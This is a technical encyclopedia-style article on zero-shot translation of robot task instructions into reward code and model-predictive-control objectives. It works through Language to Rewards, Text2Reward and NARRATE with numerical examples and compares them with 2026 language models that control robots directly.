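# Zero-shot translation of task descriptions into reward code and controller objectives

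## Rewards, controllers and what counts as a single pass

Zero-shot translation of task descriptions into objectives is a robotics technique in which a large language model turns a typed instruction, such as "open the drawer", into a short function that scores how well a robot is doing at that task. A separate algorithm, the optimizer, then searches for movements that score well. The function, or objective, is called a reward when the optimizer maximizes it and a cost when the optimizer minimizes it. A minus sign turns one into the other.

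The labour is divided this way because the text that language models train on contains plenty about what an open drawer is and very little about which torque to send to a finger joint. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, add that people tend to instruct robots by describing outcomes (stand up) rather than motor commands (apply 15 newton-metres at the hip), so an instruction is closer to an objective than to an action. Without the technique, an engineer writes the objective by hand for every new task.

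### States, actions and returns

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns by trial and error. OpenAI's introduction to the field, *Part 1*, defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment. An action is what the agent does, and a policy is the rule that picks the action, now usually a neural network that takes the state as input. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number that depends on the state, the action and sometimes the next state.

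Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, built tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo in which a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to move an object, such as a cube, to a target position. The state contains the angles and velocities of the arm's joints and the object's position, rotation and velocity. An action consists of four numbers. Three specify the gripper's desired next position relative to its current one, and the fourth specifies the desired distance between the fingers. The reward is 0 when the object is within a set tolerance of the target and −1 otherwise.

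The agent maximizes the return, which adds up the rewards $r_t$ over a whole attempt, or episode. Later rewards usually count for less:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in the episode, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Andrychowicz and colleagues set it to 0.98, which makes a reward fifty steps away worth about 36% of an immediate one. With that setting, if the cube arrives after 30 steps and stays put, the return is about −22.7. If it arrives after 60 steps, the return is about −35.1, and if it never arrives, the return approaches −50. The best policy has the highest expected return, averaged over starting positions and chance, which in this example means it delivers the cube soonest.

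### Sparse and dense rewards

The reward in the cube example is sparse, meaning it changes only on success. A gripper that nudges the cube a centimetre towards the target gets −1, the same as one that never touches it. A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing the rewards from different actions, so it has nothing to compare as long as every attempt fails.

Andrychowicz and colleagues show how badly learning can fail under a sparse reward with a toy problem. The state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips one of them, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, and a learner that starts out flipping at random will in practice never receive any reward but −1. DQN, a standard algorithm, solved the problem only up to 13 bits. A dense reward, which gives graded feedback at every step, removes the difficulty here. One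 such reward is the negative squared distance to the target row, which equals minus the number of wrong bits and so rises with every correct flip.

Even when the learner sometimes succeeds, it has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to the success. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, attribute slow learning from sparse rewards to this credit assignment problem. They trained a classifier to distinguish the steps of successful episodes from those of failed ones and added its output to the sparse reward as a bonus. Fine-tuning of a pretrained robot policy then converged roughly twice as fast, and the robot learned some tasks that it had failed to learn with the sparse reward alone.

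Sparse rewards can slow training without hurting final performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. It trained more slowly with a sparse reward (−1 per step, +100 at the target) than with a dense one but ended up performing just as well, presumably because its early attempts hit the target often enough to learn from. A gripper that has to find a cube, close on it and carry it through the air is much less likely to succeed by accident. For their pick-and-place task, Andrychowicz and colleagues at first had to start half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper.

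Andrychowicz and colleagues tried a family of dense rewards based on the distance between object and target, but training failed with every one of them on all three robot tasks: pushing, sliding and pick-and-place. Rescaling the distances, clipping the large ones and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object did not help. Training worked with a sparse reward and hindsight experience replay, which also stores a failed episode as if the object's final position had been the goal. The researchers suggest two reasons why the distance rewards failed. The policy optimizes distance, which is not the same as the success its designers want. A distance reward also penalizes every push in the wrong direction, so a clumsy policy may learn to leave the box alone, which they saw happen in some runs.

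A good dense reward therefore requires knowledge of the particular task. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite earlier work in which stacking one brick on another required a cost function with five fairly complicated, carefully weighted terms. Translation from language rests on the assumption that a language model can supply that knowledge.

### Two optimizers

Reinforcement learning is one of the two optimizers that use these objectives. The policy starts out acting more or less at random. The algorithm runs some episodes, adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that brought higher returns, and repeats. The training schedule of Andrychowicz and colleagues has 200 epochs of 50 cycles, each with 16 episodes, which makes at least 160,000 attempts at one task. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), in which a language model writes dense reward code, reports training times of about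 half an hour per task on one robot benchmark and between half an hour and ten hours on another. Once trained, the policy needs neither further planning nor the objective, but a new objective requires training again.

Model predictive control (MPC) trains nothing. It needs a model of the robot and its surroundings, typically a physics simulator, that predicts what a sequence of actions would lead to. At each control step the planner looks for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_H$ with the highest expected total reward over the next $H$ steps, where $H$ is the horizon:

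$$J(a_{1:H}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The robot carries out the current action, the planner receives the new state, and the search starts over. Constant replanning lets the controller correct for small errors in the model. It also lets someone change the objective while the robot is moving, since the next plan will follow the new one.

*Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) introduced MuJoCo MPC, the open-source software for model predictive control that several language-driven systems build on. The software offers three planners, two of which use derivatives of the objective. The third, also called Predictive Sampling, simulates a batch of random variations on the current plan and keeps the best. Howell and colleagues included it mainly for teaching and found it surprisingly competitive.

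MPC needs a model, and Xie and colleagues chose reinforcement learning for their comparisons partly because building a physics model takes a good deal of expert labour. MPC also plans over a short horizon. If no sequence of $H$ actions gets the cube to its target, a sparse objective gives every candidate plan the same score, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. MPC therefore benefits from a graded objective too, for a somewhat different reason than reinforcement learning does.

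The two optimizers also differ in how long a user takes to discover a bad objective. With MPC, the user sees within seconds that the robot is doing the wrong thing, but with reinforcement learning this can take an afternoon of computing, and then the quality of the first draft matters a great deal.

### What counts as a single pass

An objective is single-pass if the language model wrote it before anyone trained a policy or ran a controller on it, and if the robot's behaviour under earlier drafts did not influence it. The term is slightly misleading because the engineers may call the language model any number of times. Some published systems are odd cases, which are discussed below.

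A single pass can include examples in the prompt. One version of Text2Reward searches a library of instructions paired with working reward code, finds the instruction most similar to the new one, and puts that pair into the prompt. Xie and colleagues first removed the expert code for the task at hand from the library, so the model could not copy the answer. Because the library holds verified code, it may well reflect experience of what trains well, but that experience comes from other tasks, and nobody has yet run anything on the new objective.

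A single pass can also include running the code to repair errors. Text2Reward passes each draft to a Python interpreter, returns any error message (such as one about mismatched matrix shapes) to the language model, and repeats until the code runs. Xie and colleagues found that this cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. Running the code tests whether the function produces a number, but not whether a robot that maximizes that number will open the drawer.

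Yu and colleagues use two model calls in sequence. The first follows a template to expand the instruction into a description of the motion in ordinary words, and the second turns that description into code. Both calls finish before the robot moves, so the method counts as a single pass.

Each draft in a batch of ten is single-pass, but keeping the best performer is not, because somebody has to run all ten to find it. Choosing among them by reading, without running any, would still qualify. Yu and colleagues generated ten responses per task, ran each one 50 times in the controller, and plotted a pass rate, the share of tasks the system solves if it may write $N$ drafts and keep the best performer. Only the point at $N = 1$ describes what a user gets from a single untested draft. If each draft works with probability 0.3, independently of the others, one draft solves the task 30% of the time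 and the best of ten solves it 97% of the time ($1 - 0.7^{10}$).

Tuning the optimizer is a less obvious case. For each task, Xie and colleagues tuned their reinforcement learning algorithm until the oracle reward (the expert-written one that comes with the benchmark) trained as well as possible, then used the same settings for the generated code. Feedback from behaviour changed the optimizer's settings but not the reward code, so the code is still single-pass. This tuning favours the expert reward when the two are compared. However, someone with a new task has no expert reward to tune on, and might do worse than the benchmark figures suggest.

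Other procedures are clearly not single-pass. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes Eureka as writing a first reward from the environment's source code, then improving it by evolutionary search on training statistics, so only the first draft is single-pass. The prompt in *CoRe* (2026) includes the task scores and the value of each reward component from a finished training run, with advice to rewrite the whole function if the scores stay near zero. Such loops require a lot of computation because, as *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes, thousands of training updates follow each call to the model in Eureka-style methods. CARD requires less because, according to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it revises reward code using feedback from trajectories without a new training run for each revision. It is still not single-pass, since trajectories are records of behaviour.

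Human involvement does not change what counts as a single pass. Yu and colleagues taught a simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk by giving four successive instructions. The first objective was single-pass, but the later three were not, because each was based on feedback about what the robot had just done. Text2Reward has an optional stage in which users watch videos of the trained policy and comment, and the model then rewrites the reward. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) therefore lists it as a method with human involvement. But Xie and colleagues obtained their main benchmark results from first drafts, without human feedback, so those results belong here.

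### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Researchers use "zero-shot" in two largely unrelated senses. It can mean that the system produces an objective for a new task without any trials on that task, which is what "single-pass" means above. It can also describe a prompt that contains no example reward functions from other tasks, unlike a few-shot prompt. Xie and colleagues use the second sense when they compare zero-shot and few-shot versions of Text2Reward, both of which are single-pass.

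A zero-shot prompt can also lead to a final objective that is not single-pass. Xie and colleagues used zero-shot prompts to draft objectives for a cube-stacking task, then revised them over two rounds of human feedback. The prompts used by Yu and colleagues fall between zero-shot and few-shot. Their coding prompt includes one example response, which strictly counts as an example, although it is there to show the format of an answer rather than how to do a particular task. From here on, "single-pass" means without feedback from behaviour, and "zero-shot" and "few-shot" refer only to prompts.

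### Neighbouring methods

Two other ways of getting from language to reward use a neural network to produce the reward at every step. In the first, engineers train a dedicated model on labelled data to map an instruction and a situation to a reward value. Yu and colleagues object that this takes a considerable amount of labelled language for each domain. *DenseReward* (2026), a recent related method, learns to estimate progress from camera images and an instruction, using simulated successes, failures and recoveries with annotations for each phase. In the second, a general-purpose model scores the robot's behaviour while it trains. This requires a great many queries, and *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) warns that a wrong estimate of progress can steer the policy towards states that merely look successful. With single-pass translation, the language model instead finishes before the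 robot starts and produces code that an engineer can read.

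## Objectives as settings of fixed cost terms

The most restrictive way to let a language model write an objective is to give it a fixed set of cost terms and let it fill in the targets. Language to Rewards, a system by Yu and colleagues, takes this approach. Engineers wrote a few generic terms for each robot, such as one for torso height and one for the distance between two objects. GPT-4 picks the terms that suit an instruction and sets their target values, and MuJoCo MPC searches for movements that reduce the cost.

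### The formula and who fills it in

Every objective in the system has the same form:

$$R(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a}) = -\sum_{i=0}^{M} w_i \cdot n_i\big(r_i(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a}, \psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ is a residual term, which equals zero when the robot gets one aspect of the task right. For torso height, the residual is $h - \psi$, where $h$ is the actual height and the parameter $\psi$ is the target height. The norm $n_i$ turns the residual into a nonnegative number that is smallest when the residual is zero. The system squares every residual, so an error of 20 cm is penalized four times as much as one of 10 cm. The weight $w_i$ sets how much the term counts.

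The engineers fix the residuals, the norm and the default weights. For a four-legged robot they wrote twenty terms, eight for the torso (its position, height, three angles and three speeds) and three for the position of each foot. For a robot arm with a hand they wrote five. The functions the model may call have no argument for a weight, although Yu and colleagues describe the model as adjusting both the parameters and the weights. In practice it sets targets and switches terms on or off, except for the torso's height, pitch and roll, which it cannot switch off because the prompt requires a number for each.

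These limits prevent many bugs. Because GPT-4 can only produce sums of squares, it cannot write a cost that falls without bound or one that jumps where the planner needs it to be smooth. It can still choose a wrong target, omit a term the task needs, or include one that gets in the way, and the published examples contain a case of each. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the limits also reduce flexibility; a reward that changes over time, for example, would need a redesigned prompt.

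### Two model calls and a planner

For the instruction "Make the robot stand upright on two back feet like a human," the first model call, the Motion Descriptor, gives GPT-4 a template for describing a robot dog's posture and movement. The template has blanks for the torso's pitch, roll and height, a choice between facing a compass direction and turning at some speed, and optional lines for lifting a foot or stepping at a given frequency. Many blanks have defaults, such as 0.3 m for torso height.

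Twelve rules come after the form. One requires the model to assume that the robot can do anything, however hard the task. Another gives the height of the torso's centre as about 0.3 m when the robot stands on four feet and about 0.65 m when it stands on two. A sensible form for this instruction therefore sets the torso height to 0.65 m and the pitch to 90 degrees.

The second call, the Reward Coder, receives the completed form and descriptions of the available functions. Its rules forbid inventing functions or using any library except numpy, and tell the model to write down a best guess instead of calculating where things are. The resulting program is a short list of settings. The one for this instruction, shown on Yu and colleagues' project page, opens with `set_torso_targets(0.65, np.deg2rad(90), ...)`, where the remaining arguments specify no roll, a position at the origin and a heading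 of due east. Four more calls put the hind feet on the ground and the front feet at a height of 0.65 m.

This required little knowledge from GPT-4, because the prompt already supplied the 0.65. Other programs on the project page draw on more. For "Sit like a dog", GPT-4 set the torso height to 0.15 m and the pitch to 45 degrees, with all four feet on the ground, although no rule in the prompt describes sitting. Given an instruction that it was late afternoon and the robot should head for the sunset, it set the heading to west and the walking speed to 0.5 m/s. It also timed the steps as a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs step together.

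The settings then go to MuJoCo MPC. Yu and colleagues used a different planner for each robot. For legged motion they chose iLQG, which treats the robot's dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic near the current plan, solves that easier problem, and repeats from the improved plan. It produces smooth and accurate movements but relies on derivatives, which is why the norm must be twice differentiable. Manipulation is less smooth, because a finger either touches the apple or doesn't, so a small change in the plan can have no effect or quite a large one. For those tasks they used Predictive Sampling, which needs no derivatives.

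### Standing up in numbers

The planner's standing objective has two main terms, height and pitch, with default weights of 1.0 and 0.6. The system measures angles in radians, so 90 degrees is about 1.57. "Halfway" here means a torso height of 0.475 m and a pitch of 45 degrees.

| Term | Start | Target | Weight | Cost at start | Cost halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 0.30 m | 0.65 m | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
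| Torso pitch | 0° | 90° | 0.6 | 1.48 | 0.37 |
| Sum | | | | 1.60 | 0.40 |

Halving both errors cuts the cost to a quarter, from 1.60 to 0.40, and any small movement in the right direction also lowers it, so a planner with a short horizon can still distinguish better plans from worse ones. The cost curve is steepest at the beginning and nearly flat at the end, and with ten degrees to go the pitch term is only 0.02.

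The pitch term makes up more than 90% of the initial cost. The engineers chose the weights to give all terms about the same magnitude, but in this task the pitch term is twelve times the height term, because 90 degrees is about 1.57 in radians and 35 cm is only 0.35 in metres. The model cannot correct this imbalance. It probably does little harm here, since a robot dog can hardly hold its torso vertical without also raising it, but in a task with competing aims, the engineers' default weights would determine the balance between them, whatever the instruction said.

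The default weight for a foot's height is 2. If the system measures that height from the ground, as the function's description suggests, each front foot starts with a cost of $2 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.85$. Together the front feet add 1.69, more than the torso terms combined, although the instruction doesn't mention the front paws. When Yu and colleagues used the same opening instruction in their moonwalk demonstration, their next message told the system that it did not need to keep the front paws at a certain height and could leave that to the controller. The first draft therefore contained a large cost that they did not want, and they had to watch the robot to notice it.

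### What the experiment measured

Yu and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 17 tasks, nine for the robot dog and eight for a Franka arm with a Shadow hand, which together have 27 degrees of freedom. The dog's tasks included facing the sunrise, rolling over, and spinning with two diagonal paws in the air. The hand had to touch, lift, move and flip objects, set them upright, lift two objects at once, turn on a faucet and open a drawer. Each task had an expected result. For example, an object to be lifted to 0.5 m had to stay above 0.4 m for a second, and a moved object had to end up within 10 cm of its destination.

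GPT-4 wrote ten drafts per task, and each draft was run 50 times. The 50 runs measure how dependably the planner carries out a given draft. Only the ten drafts can be used to estimate how dependably GPT-4 writes a good objective, and ten is a small sample. If seven of them work, the true rate could easily be 50% or 85%.

The planner was more reliable than the language model. Given the right objective, it succeeded almost every time on most tasks, though it was less consistent on those that need dynamic motion or precision, such as standing on two feet or setting a banana upright. Most of the other failures therefore began with what the language model wrote.

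Yu and colleagues report that Language to Rewards reliably handles 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code as Policies, in which the model writes a program out of ready-made robot skills. Language to Rewards did clearly better than the alternatives on 11 of the 17 tasks and about as well on the other six.

Neither the abstract nor the discussion of the results gives the number of drafts behind the 90% figure. It is most likely the level at which the pass-rate curve flattens out, with up to ten drafts to choose from. The researchers take this level as the share of tasks the system can solve given enough attempts. A user who takes the first draft can therefore expect a pass rate of at most 90% on these tasks, and probably less. The comparison with Code as Policies is more reliable, provided both figures allow the same number of drafts.

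### Why the drawer stays shut without a second term

Yu and colleagues also ran the system without the Motion Descriptor, having GPT-4 write reward code directly from the instruction. This version solved some tasks but failed on those that take more reasoning. For opening a drawer, it often rewarded only the drawer being open and left out any term for bringing the hand to the handle. A published sample for the faucet has the same gap, with `set_joint_fraction_reward("faucet", 1)` as its only term.

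This objective is lowest when the drawer is fully open, as the user asked, and it is graded, because a half-open drawer has a lower cost than a closed one. The residual is the drawer's current opening, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the target of 1, and the default weight is 10, so a closed drawer has a cost of $10 \times (0-1)^2 = 10$. But if the hand starts some distance from the handle, every short plan leaves the drawer closed and therefore has a cost of exactly 10 at every step. As with a sparse objective, Predictive Sampling then can't distinguish random variations that move the hand closer from those that don't. A planner that uses derivatives would do no better, since the derivative is zero.

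The full system adds `set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")`, with a weight of 5. If the palm is 40 cm from the handle, the extra term equals $5 \times 0.4^2 = 0.8$, and moving 10 cm closer reduces it to 0.45. That difference is enough for the planner to move the hand toward the handle. Once the hand is near, some of the planner's random variations will catch the handle and pull the drawer slightly open. Opening it by 10% lowers the main term from 10 to 8.1. The planner finds gripping and pulling by itself in simulation, since neither term specifies them.

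The absence of the Motion Descriptor's separate reasoning step only partly explains the missing term. The form for the robot hand begins with a required line stating what the palm should move close to, and the drawer handle is one of the options. Engineers had built into the form the knowledge that a hand has to reach an object before moving it, so GPT-4 only had to pick the right object. The ablation removes both the form and the separate reasoning step, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A test that kept the single call but added a rule about always giving the palm a target would have separated their effects. Someone also has to write such a form for each new type of robot.

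### The comparison with Code as Policies

The Code as Policies baseline had its own small set of functions. For the robot dog, the model could make the robot walk, turn it to a heading, or set the joint angles of each leg, and the prompt included example joint angles for standing, sitting and lifting a foot. For the hand, the model could move the palm to a position, open or close the fingers, and look up the position of an object or joint.

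With these tools, GPT-4 did well on tasks that a skill already covers, such as touching an object, and on tasks close to an example, such as sitting down. It did badly on other tasks. To make the robot dog stand on two feet, GPT-4 had to guess three angles for each of four legs, and no planner corrected the robot if it began to tip over. A sample program for the faucet moves the hand to the handle, closes the fingers, reads the position of the faucet's joint, and opens the fingers without turning the handle.

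That program could hardly have done much better. It could move the hand only by sending the palm to a position, with no control over the wrist's orientation or individual fingers, which makes flipping a bowl nearly impossible. The cost terms, on the other hand, included an object's orientation, its height and how far a drawer or faucet is open, which cover nearly everything in the eight manipulation tasks. The 40-point gap is therefore partly due to the cost terms suiting the tasks better than the baseline's skills did. An engineer could have given the baseline a skill for flipping bowls.

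This objection casts more doubt on the number than on the conclusion. Someone has to program or train a flipping skill to carry out the whole movement for bowls of different sizes in different places. The orientation term contains only a subtraction, and it works for bowls, boxes and bananas because the planner computes the movement afresh each time. The experiment supports the claim that a few easily written cost terms handle more tasks than a few easily built skills. It provides little evidence about how cost terms would compare with a rich library of skills.

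### Simulated motors and real ones

An objective can look better in simulation than it would on a physical robot, because the planner will use whatever strength and speed the simulated robot has. In the notes to the released code, Google DeepMind's *language_to_reward_2023*, the developers write that the published version of the moonwalk used an older model of the robot with "unrealistically strong actuators." The demonstration is still good evidence that GPT-4 can translate a request for a moonwalk into cost settings, but it does little to show that a physical robot dog could follow them. The moonwalk begins from the two-legged stance, so the standing task in the benchmark may well have benefited from the same actuators.

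Yu and colleagues met the same problem when they moved to a real arm, where a camera and a detection model located the objects. The planner produced fast, dexterous manoeuvres that the hardware could not perform, so they wrote an extra term to slow it down. The term penalizes gripper and joint speeds above set limits, as well as fast object motion. It also rewards keeping the gripper open away from objects and closing it near one, which none of the simulated objectives do. With this term, the arm pushed and grasped objects, though Yu and colleagues give no success rates for either.

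### The argument for asking for objectives

The argument for this kind of interface is that people describe outcomes, language models have far more knowledge of outcomes than of motor commands (which also differ between robots), and an optimizer can work out the commands from an objective.

The first premise holds up well. "Open the drawer" and "sit down" describe results. Some requests concern the manner of a movement, and Yu and colleagues concede that "walk gracefully" would be hard to express in their system. The moonwalk is another such request. The model's first attempt was wrong, and the user had to explain that a moonwalk means walking backward while swinging the feet as if walking forward. But this explanation still described a visible motion, which the terms for body speed and foot swing could express, and the user did not have to mention joints.

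An optimizer can find the commands when there is a good simulator, as the near-perfect execution of correct objectives shows, though the doubts about motors still apply.

The premise about motor commands was a claim about the language models of 2023, and it has aged the most.

### Language models that drive robots themselves

For joint-level commands, the premise still had strong support in mid-2026. In the Anthropic study *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models several ways to control the same robots, from setting motor torques at every step to steering a pretrained policy with high-level commands. Models that had to drive the joints themselves mostly failed. No model ever got a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, up from the floor. The researchers also had to pause the simulator while the models worked out each command, because real-time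 control would need about 83 commands a second and the models managed one every few seconds.

The models did better when they instead wrote Python programs that compute the torques. Several of these programs kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, close to the limit of the test.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, found a similar boundary between tasks whose actions are gripper displacements and tasks whose actions are joint torques. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the states and actions and the code of the reward function, and asked it for a program that maximizes the reward. In each round the model wrote ten programs, then revised them based on how the best one had performed. The resulting programs matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in 15 of 19 environments. They fell short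 on a suite of MuJoCo tasks in which an action is a set of joint torques. On four robot-arm tasks in which an action is a displacement of the gripper, the method learned from far fewer trials than reinforcement learning needed.

This experiment is more about optimization than about specifying the objective. The model took over the search for good behaviour, but somebody still had to supply a reward function. The agent in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* worked without a designed reward. It examined images from each failed trial, diagnosed the cause of the failure and rewrote the controller. It reached 100% success on two simulated manipulation tasks and 91% on a third, stacking.

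By the autumn of 2026 the premise no longer held for gripper positions. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, published in October, describes GPT-6 Astra as choosing a gripper's exact positions itself, where earlier general-purpose models had left this to a specialized robot model. Astra was briefly the top-ranked system on RoboDojo, a simulation benchmark with 42 tasks. The ranking is weaker evidence of motor skill than it seems, because several of the tasks reward general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra excelled at these tasks and struggled with precise manipulation, while the best specialized models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

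Precision has also improved since then. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) ranks language models first and second in its November index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. On precision tasks, the leader's odds of success rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress.

The broadest test of whole-body control is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which nine models controlled a simulated G1 by writing and running code. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten household and industrial tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. Astra also succeeded in every episode of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part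 onto a cart. But the models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

This test has limited implications for the 2023 argument, partly because the models did not control all of the robot. A separate controller kept it balanced, as Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, so somebody else had already solved the part of the problem where torques matter most. The models did badly at grasping, which nobody had solved for them. In every successful transfer of a box to a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it.

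The other difference is practice. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep the notes and code it wrote, whereas Language to Rewards produces its objective before the robot has moved. Practice seems to matter a great deal for direct control. On simple control tasks, Berman and colleagues found that newer models were hardly better than older ones on the first attempt but outperformed them on later ones, with Claude Mythos Preview as a partial exception. In CaP-X, a test of robot programs written by twelve frontier models, none of the models matched the reliability of human-written programs in one attempt, and even the best failed without human-designed abstractions, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*.

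The premise is too broad, because current models are good at specifying where a hand should go, though they still seem poor at specifying the torques that take it there. Repeating the 2023 comparison with a 2026 model would probably show a smaller gap between cost terms and skills, at least for tasks that consist of moving a hand to the right places.

Even where the premise holds, a model may not do better by writing an objective, because that is difficult too. Berman and colleagues had models train policies by reinforcement learning on three simple control tasks, which included designing the reward. Nearly all the models did worse this way than when they wrote a controller directly. The comparison puts writing objectives at some disadvantage, since the models also had to define the environment and manage the training. In Language to Rewards, engineers had already done that work and written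 the cost terms.

Language models' slowness is now a better reason to ask them for objectives than their ignorance is. Astra pauses for seconds between movements, and the essay *Robot-Use Agents* lists the delay between commands among the main remaining limits of robots that language models operate. The delay also costs money. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used physical arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average processing cost of $164.34 per attempt. After a change to the control software let the model send several commands per response, it succeeded in all 10, and the time fell to 4 minutes and the cost to $12.72. Language to Rewards reduces the waiting further by calling the model only twice per instruction and leaving every later correction to the planner.

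## Objectives as free-form costs with hard constraints

In Language to Rewards, an objective can contain only terms that engineers have already written, and those terms can penalize a disastrous movement but not rule it out. *NARRATE* (Ismail, Arbues and colleagues, 2024) drops the list of terms. GPT-4 writes the cost itself as a mathematical expression, along with constraints that the planned movement must satisfy, and MPC plans with both.

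### From an instruction to motor torques

The first model call, the Task Planner, receives the instruction, a list of the objects on the table, a description of the robot and a few worked examples. It splits the instruction into subtasks written in ordinary language. The second, the Optimization Designer, takes one subtask at a time and returns a cost $c$ and lists of equality constraints $h$ and inequality constraints $g$. It writes them in CasADi, a library that handles formulas symbolically and passes them to a numerical solver. The Designer can also open or close the gripper with a ready-made command.

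At every control step, MPC then solves this problem:

$$\min_{x,\,u} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k, u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\, u_k, \quad h(x_k, u_k) = 0, \quad g(x_k, u_k) \le 0$$

The state $x$ consists of four numbers, the gripper's position and its rotation about the vertical axis, and $u$ is how fast they change. A hard constraint is a condition that every plan must satisfy, even if breaking it would lower the cost. The engineers supply two of their own, which keep the gripper above the table and limit its speed. An impedance controller then computes the motor torques, pulling the gripper towards the planned path like a spring and damper.

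NARRATE's planning model treats the gripper as a point that goes wherever it is sent. This keeps planning fast but limits what an objective can describe. The simulator in Language to Rewards included the drawer, so "the drawer is open" was a usable objective and the planner found a pulling motion. In NARRATE's planning model, only the gripper moves, so a cost on the drawer's opening would be the same for every plan. The Task Planner therefore has to break the outcome down into gripper movements, and GPT-4 has to specify where the gripper should go, which leaves the language model with some of the work that the optimizer did in Language to Rewards.

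### One subtask in numbers

Ismail and colleagues illustrate the method with the subtask "move on top of the blue cube avoiding collisions with red and green cubes." They print this cost:

$$c = \lVert D\,(x - x_{\text{blue}} + [0, 0, d]) \rVert^2$$

and these constraints:

$$d_{\min} - \lVert D\,(x - x_{\text{red}}) \rVert \le 0, \qquad d_{\min} - \lVert D\,(x - x_{\text{green}}) \rVert \le 0$$

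The matrix $D$ removes the rotation, $d$ is the side length of a cube, and $d_{\min}$ is half of that.

The offset in the printed cost has the wrong sign. The squared length is smallest when the vector inside is zero, which happens at $x = x_{\text{blue}} - [0,0,d]$, a point below the blue cube. If the cubes are 4 cm wide and the blue one stands on the table at the origin, its centre is 2 cm up and the lowest cost is 2 cm under the tabletop. The engineers' constraint would stop the gripper at the table surface, but to get there it would have to go through the blue cube, which neither collision constraint covers. This is almost certainly a misprint, because a robot with this cost could hardly have stacked anything, and the generated code that Ismail and colleagues reproduce for another task brackets the offset correctly.

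With the sign corrected, the target is (0, 0, 6) in centimetres. Suppose the red cube's centre is at (10, 0, 2), the green cube's is at (0, 10, 2), and the gripper starts on the far side of the red cube at (20, 0, 2), where the cost is 416. At (11, 0, 3), roughly on the way to the target, the cost falls to $11^2 + 3^2 = 130$. The green cube is 14.9 cm from this position, which satisfies its constraint. But the centre of the red cube is only 1.4 cm away, so the first constraint evaluates to $2 - 1.4 = 0.6$. Because this is above zero, the position is not allowed, and the planner has to go over or around the red cube.

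The printed margin is also too small. A sphere with a radius of 2 cm just touches the faces of a 4 cm cube and leaves the corners outside. The point (11.5, 1.5, 3.5) is inside the red cube but 2.6 cm from its centre, so it satisfies the constraint. The constraint also doesn't account for the width of the fingers or of any cube they are holding. The experiments presumably used larger margins, given how few collisions there were.

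### Hard constraints and heavy weights

An engineer could instead add a penalty with a large weight to the cost. Suppose the cost is $x^2$, where $x$ is the gripper's distance from a point in centimetres, and the gripper should stay at least 2 cm away. If the penalty is $w$ times the square of the shortfall, the planner minimizes $x^2 + w(2 - x)^2$, which gives $x = 2w/(1+w)$. That is 1.82 cm with a weight of 10 and 1.98 cm with a weight of 100. A hard constraint would keep the gripper at exactly 2 cm, but with a penalty it always ends up slightly closer, because a very small shortfall adds almost nothing to the cost.

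A penalty that jumps at a threshold is closer to a hard constraint than one that rises gradually. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026), a language model adjusts the weights of a car's cost function in response to requests such as "Please be quick." One term adds a very large fixed amount to any trajectory whose estimated collision probability exceeds a threshold, and the language model cannot change this term's weight. The planner compares sampled trajectories by cost, so in practice it avoids penalized trajectories whenever it has sampled a lower-cost one.

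An advantage of a heavy weight over a hard constraint is that the planner still returns the least bad plan when every option is bad. With a hard constraint, there may be no plan to return. For example, if someone slides the red cube to within 2 cm of the gripper and the constraint covers the starting position, every plan violates it.

Constraints can also hold two things at a fixed distance. For a task in which two arms carry a frying pan to the stove, GPT-4 wrote a cost that pulls both grippers to the same point, 10 cm above the stove, and an equality constraint that keeps the distance between them at its initial value. With the cost alone, the grippers would meet at that point and drop the pan. The constraint prevents this, so the cost is lowest when they are on opposite sides of the point, with the pan between them.

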